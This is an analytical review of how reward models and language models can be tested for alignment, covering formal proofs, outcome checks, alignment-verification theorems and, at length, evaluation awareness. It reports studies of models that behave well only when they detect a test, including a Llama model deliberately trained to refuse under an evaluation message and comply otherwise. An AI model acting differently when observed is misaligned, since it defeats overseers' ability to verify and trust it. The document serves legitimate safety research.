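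Developers could test the simulated beliefs separately by planting flaws in some programs, asking raters to list every flaw they notice, and checking whether the beliefs predict the lists. This wouldn't require trusting the reward model. But developers can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody already knows about, and the inference still fails for a kind that no rater recognises.

### Proofs and later outcomes

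For some tasks, people can check an answer without judging it themselves. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. People who couldn't follow the proof can still rely on the result, and confident writing or a familiar format doesn't affect it.

A formal proof establishes that a precise statement follows from stated assumptions, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. Somebody has to notice that the developer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Proofs can therefore cover correctness and the absence of precisely defined faults, but not whether an explanation is clear or a program is worth having.

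Testers can use proofs to examine a reward model that scores ordinary writing. They could take a verified proof, replace one step with a false one, and see whether the model scores the original higher. If they first translate both versions into prose, they also have to check that the translation preserves the error.

Later events can settle other questions. A tester might have a reward model score two forecasts of whether a law will pass by June, and then wait until June. Nobody knew the answer when the model was trained, so the model can't have memorised it, and the raters' opinions don't affect the result. This resembles sandwiching, except that the outcome provides the correct answer instead of experts. Testers who don't want to wait could use unpublished results from experiments that have already finished.

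Outcomes are noisy because good advice can turn out badly. Suppose 70% of patients recover with one treatment and 60% with another. With one patient on each treatment, there is an 18% chance that only the patient on the worse treatment recovers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to randomly assign about 350 patients to each treatment.

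Judging by outcomes also misses effects that nobody measures or that appear after the measurement ends. Recovery rates measure whether medical advice worked, but not whether it was kind or respected the patient's wishes. A policy judged on this year's profits could do well by postponing repairs until next year. If an action could do irreversible harm, it needs to be judged before anyone takes it.

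### Whether measurement needs a formal goal

Proofs and outcomes each cover a part of the intended goal that somebody has managed to define. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that this is a general limit. To measure how closely a system's objective matches the true one, testers would first have to express the true objective formally, but developers use proxies because they can't do that. If they had a reliable measure of the gap, they could use it to design a better proxy. LaCroix concludes that testers cannot, even in principle, measure the degree of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, though he accepts that they may be able to check a proxy for simple, well-specified tasks.

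Tests can provide evidence about complex goals even when nobody can define those goals formally. Christiano and colleagues had no formula for a backflip, but people could say which of two attempts was better. In Sober's account, testers need only a case in which two hypotheses predict different results and enough independent support for the assumptions behind those predictions. Suppose security experts, without a formal definition of good software, find a serious flaw in 50 programs. If a reward model scores those programs higher than sound ones, this is strong evidence that the model doesn't track the goal on such code.

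Developers who know about a fault may still be unable to design the right objective. They could train the reward model on the 50 programs until it ranks them correctly, but it might have learned only to recognise those programs. They would have to test it on new programs to find out.

LaCroix's argument is much stronger for a single score for alignment as a whole. Suppose reward model A ranks 95% of factual answers and 60% of sensitive conversations correctly, while B ranks 80% of each correctly. If both kinds of case count equally, B scores higher, by 80% to 77.5%. If factual answers make up 90% of the score, A scores higher, by 91.5% to 80%. Choosing the weights means deciding what matters and to whom, and LaCroix emphasises that developers, users and other people affected by a system may disagree about this. Testers can avoid the choice only when one model does at least as well as the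 other on every kind of case.

Testers can therefore compare rivals without a formal objective, but they still need some cases where people know which answer is better. They have no such cases for tasks that nobody can judge and that neither proofs nor later outcomes can settle.

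## Whether a finite test can settle the question

Even where people can tell which answer is better, they can check only a small share of the answers a reward model will score. Whether that can be enough depends on what is assumed about the system. One theorem shows that a few questions can establish that a system's goal is acceptable, while another, under different assumptions, shows that a finite test of behaviour cannot.

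### When a few questions are enough

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for something like a driving test that a person could give to any robot. They assume the robot is *rational*, meaning it always takes an action that is best by its own reward. They also assume this reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows and uses in their own reward. The robot is aligned if every action that is best by its reward is also best by the tester's.

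Suppose a tester sets a delivery robot's reward by deducting 1 point for each minute it takes and 5 points for each flower bed it drives over.

| Route | Minutes | Flower beds | Tester's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 7 | 1 | −12 |
| C | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| D | 9 | 2 | −19 |

The robot deducts *t* points per minute and *f* per flower bed, and the tester knows neither number. The robot prefers A to B if 10t < 7t + f, which means f > 3t. It prefers A to C if 10t < 16t, which means t > 0. On a graph with *t* across and *f* up, each condition holds on one side of a straight line through the origin, and both hold in a wedge. A robot with any pair of values in the wedge takes route A, whether it deducts 1 and 5 points, 1 and 4, or 2 and 100.

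The tester therefore only needs to ask whether the robot prefers A to B and A to C. A question about D would add nothing, because its condition, t < 2f, holds everywhere in the wedge. Even with a thousand routes, two questions would be enough, because a wedge has only two sides. With more features the region can have more sides, but a computer can find and remove the redundant questions.

The robot must strictly prefer A, because a robot that deducted nothing for either feature might take A but might equally drive over the flower beds.

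In simulated grid worlds, tests of this kind classified every robot correctly. Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulation where they had to infer the tester's reward from comparisons. With a simulated tester, the best tests made no errors, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with human preferences, accuracy was 72%.

The same paper shows that no finite number of observations can verify that a robot is aligned if the robot might not be rational and testers can only watch what it does. For example, a robot with a 99% chance of picking the right action on each check has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks.

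### Two questions for every environment

The wedge guarantees good behaviour only in the neighbourhood with these four routes. Suppose that elsewhere the robot can avoid one flower bed by driving 4.5 minutes longer. The tester would prefer the detour, since 4.5 is less than 5. A robot that deducts 1 point per minute and 4 per flower bed passes the test, but it would drive over this flower bed because 4.5 is more than 4.

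Brown and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which covers every environment with the same possible situations and the same reward for each. It doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, but the tester must be able to build any environment they like.

The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst situation is worth 0 and the best 1. Suppose the tester values some other situation at 0.7 and allows a margin of 0.05. In the first test environment, the robot can stay in that situation forever or take a gamble with a 65% chance of the best situation and a 35% chance of the worst. In the second, the gamble has a 75% chance of the best situation and a 25% chance of the worst. If staying is best for the robot in the first environment and gambling is best in the second, the robot's rescaled value for that situation lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

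Both environments offer such a choice in every situation except the best and the worst. A robot that chooses correctly throughout has a reward so close to the tester's that it can never fall short of the best possible behaviour by more than a chosen amount ε. The margin this requires is

margin = ε(1 − γ)/2

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one's. If γ is 0.99, rewards over all time can add up to at most 100 points. Limiting the shortfall to 1 point then requires a margin of only 0.005.

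The test has only two questions because each one asks for the robot's complete policy, a choice for every situation. With a million situations, the robot has to make about two million choices. Testers could not run this test on a language model, which has far more than two million possible answers.

### Where neural reward models break the assumptions

A reward model is in one respect easier to test than a robot, because testers can read its scores directly. If the score were a weighted sum of 20 known features, the scores for 20 well-chosen inputs would determine all the weights.

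The last layer of a standard reward model computes a weighted sum of activations, and Brown and colleagues point out that features can come from a neural network. But developers already have those weights. They don't know what activations new text will produce, so they can't tell which untested answers will score highly. The tester's goal would also have to be a weighted sum of the same activations. If none of the activations distinguished a true claim from a plausible one, no choice of weights could express a preference for truth.

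The first theorem also assumes that testers know their own reward exactly, but developers have labels from raters who sometimes make mistakes. And a policy trained on a reward model is not fully rational, because training may stop before it finds the best answers.

Both theorems also take for granted that the robot has the same reward during the test as at any other time.

### Systems that respond to signs of a test

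Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops that last assumption. The argument uses four terms:

- An *evaluation regime* is a test procedure, which can produce only a finite set of interactions.
- A *hypothesis* about a system specifies how it behaves in every possible interaction, including those outside the test.
- A system is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on anything that carries information about whether a test is under way. This need not involve any intention. A system that behaves well only when a question has a layout common in tests would qualify.
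- *Normative indistinguishability* arises when different hypotheses about a system's alignment give the same probability to everything that the evaluator could observe.

The theorem has three conditions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on signs of testing.
3. Two of the hypotheses imply the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and different behaviour elsewhere.

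Under these conditions, no test of behaviour within the regime can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the system's replies, averaged over the signs of testing that may be present. The evaluator follows the same procedure whichever hypothesis is true, and by the third condition the replies also have the same probabilities. Each possible set of test data therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses. Passing the test narrows the possibilities to a class of hypotheses, which may include one that, like Sober's trickster, fits every observation testers can make.

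The proof depends almost entirely on the third condition, which assumes that an indistinguishable pair exists. It would hold even if neither system responded to signs of testing. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is conditional and not a universal impossibility.

Evaluation awareness still matters because it undermines random sampling, the usual way of dealing with untested cases. If testers draw 300 cases at random from real use and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. They can't draw this conclusion if the system can recognise the cases as tests, because it may behave differently in real use.

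Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always line the safe path. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

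The possible difference is smaller when tests are harder to recognise. If test and real cases are equally common, then

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about the regime)

The difference is the largest gap between test and real use in the probability of any kind of behaviour. The information is how much the system's possible observations, taken together, reveal about whether it is in a test or in real use. If the only clue is right 55% of the time, the information is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms), and the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points, which rules out very little.

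Santos-Grueiro also built an evaluation-aware system by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output the label "refuse" after an opening message that announced an evaluation, and "comply" after one that announced real use. On new prompts with the same two messages, it gave the intended label every time. A tester who always used the evaluation message would only see the model refuse.

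With paraphrased messages, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of the cases it gave no valid label, and in nearly all the others it chose "refuse". It chose "refuse" slightly more often when the paraphrase announced real use (501 times) than an evaluation (458 times). It had apparently learned to recognise particular wording rather than evaluations in general. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a system of this kind, but the model was trained on examples of exactly this behaviour. We don't know how often it arises unintentionally.

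### From policies to reward models

The theorem is about policies, so it applies directly to tests of the training claim, which is that a policy trained on the reward model performs well on the intended goal. A standard reward model only assigns a number to a fixed text, and its usual training doesn't reward it for hiding faults from testers. But its scores can still depend on features found only in test sets.

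Suppose the training pairs penalised invented facts only in answers to exam-style questions. The reward model might then rank 95% of pairs correctly on an exam-style benchmark but only 60% on everyday questions. Santos-Grueiro calls this kind of dependence on question style incidental, as opposed to strategic, and the theorem covers both. Testers could discover this dependence by rewriting the exam questions in everyday language, but only if they thought of style as a possible cause.

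Language models that act as judges react to such details. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that every judge it tested gave different scores after superficial changes to the scoring instructions, though stronger judges were less affected. Some changes helped, and GPT-4o's scores usually agreed better with the reference scores when the scale used Roman numerals. This sensitivity to the form of the test doesn't show that the judges recognised it as a test.

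A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, is closer to the theorem's case. It could write that a question looks like a benchmark item and then apply a stricter standard. Testers can look for such remarks, but the written reasoning may omit what influenced the verdict.

Reward models also have an advantage over policies here, because developers can take a random sample of the answers that a reward model has already scored during a training run and ask experts to judge them. The reward model can't have responded to signs of testing when it scored them, because nobody had yet chosen the answers for the test. The ordinary calculation for 300 random cases then applies, provided the experts' judgements are right. The result covers only the kinds of answers that the policy was giving at that point in training, so developers would have to repeat the check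 as the policy changes.

### How well language models recognise tests

Measurements on general language models give some idea of what the networks behind reward models and judges can recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave finished transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to 12 language models and asked several questions about where each came from. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

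The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *EvalDetectBench* builds on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model carrying out tasks as an agent.

If the models' ratings of test and real transcripts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean the models could tell them apart about 81% of the time. With that accuracy, the rate of a behaviour could differ by roughly 60 percentage points between tests and real use.

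Some of this apparent recognition may come from how the researchers collected the transcripts. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts that the same six models had written. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. A model might therefore seem to recognise tests when it is partly recognising another model's style. AUROC also fell by up to 0.08 when the researchers used a fixed set of questions instead of choosing the best ones for each model.

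The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which altering activations linked to recognising tests changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is more direct evidence that some models act on this information.

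Better test design may not remove all the signs of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some high-stakes tasks probably occur only in tests currently, so the task itself can reveal the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

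### Is this just ordinary inductive uncertainty?

One reply to the negative theorem is that no science could meet its standard. Physicists can predict eclipses even though finite observations never prove a general claim.

Infinitely many reward functions fit any finite set of training data, but learning methods don't pick among them at random. Neural networks tend towards simpler functions, which makes most of the absurd ones very unlikely. People sometimes argue that a trained system will almost certainly have learned an unacceptable reward function, because only a tiny share of those that fit are acceptable. That argument ignores this tendency, and it would also imply that nobody could ever predict anything from a graph, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points.

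The negative theorem doesn't depend on counting functions, however. Suppose a tester initially gives these probabilities to three hypotheses about a reward model:

| Hypothesis | Before the test | After passing |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the intended goal everywhere | 60% | 95% |
| It follows the goal only on test-like cases | 3% | 5% |
| It has a fault that the test would reveal | 37% | 0% |

Passing the test is strong evidence against the third hypothesis, so the test was worth running. But the first hypothesis is still 20 times as probable as the second, just as it was before the test, and more tests of the same kind would not change this ratio.

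The reply therefore does not explain where the figure of 20 comes from. A preference for simplicity supports that figure only if following the goal everywhere is simpler for the network than following it in only some cases. It may not be simpler if most of the carefully checked labels come from cases that look like tests. "Reward what raters approve of" may also be a simpler rule than "reward what is good". Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards had already shown that simplicity alone can fail to identify the right goal.

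Santos-Grueiro argues that the Llama experiment answers the appeal to simplicity, because a small amount of ordinary training was enough to create a dependence on the message. But the simplest rule that fit those training examples was one that depended on the message. A better experiment would train many reward models on ordinary preference pairs in which the most carefully labeled pairs tend to share a certain layout. Researchers could then count how many of the models apply the careful standard only when that layout is present.

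The comparison with other sciences is also incomplete. A planet moves the same way whether or not an astronomer is watching, but people may behave differently when they know they are being observed, so psychology is a closer comparison. One remedy is to observe people without their knowledge. Researchers can do much the same with a reward model by having it score answers before they choose the test sample.

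### What internal evidence can rule out

A second reply is that testers don't have to rely on behaviour alone. Santos-Grueiro suggests including activations in the test data, since two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently. Where they do, activations could rule out some of the hypotheses that fit the behaviour.

A probe that finds signs of testing inside a network doesn't show that the network uses them. Heidari and colleagues probed six open-weight language models, deriving each probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an evaluator. In the best layer of every model, the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. In the two models whose earlier versions were available, the distinction was already present before fine-tuning. The probe may also have picked up other differences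 between casual conversations and test questions.

The probes were poor predictors of what the models would write. On 1,000 questions from the honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model recognised a test. The correlation between the probe's reading and such signs stayed below 0.19 in every layer. For four of the six models, even the highest correlation was no better than the correlation for a random direction in the activations.

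Altering the activations gave clearer results. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side in four models, mentions of testing increased in three. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest increase was about 0.7 points in one of these three models and 0.2 in another. Testers could do the reverse with a reward model by suppressing the direction while the model scores a benchmark. If accuracy fell, and suppressing random directions had no such effect, that would be evidence that the scores depend on signs of testing. If nothing changed, testers would learn less, because the scores might depend on a sign that the probe had missed.

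Activations also come from a finite number of texts. Two reward models could have the same activations on every text in a test but different ones on other texts, so adding activations to the data rules out some hypotheses but may still leave more than one.

The weights are a different kind of evidence from test results because, together with the network's design, they determine the score of every possible text. Developers who have the weights therefore have a complete description of the reward model, but to use it they would need a way to derive general claims from billions of numbers, such as that layout never changes which of two answers scores higher. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can provide robust guarantees, and says that linking particular internal features to robust alignment remains an open problem.
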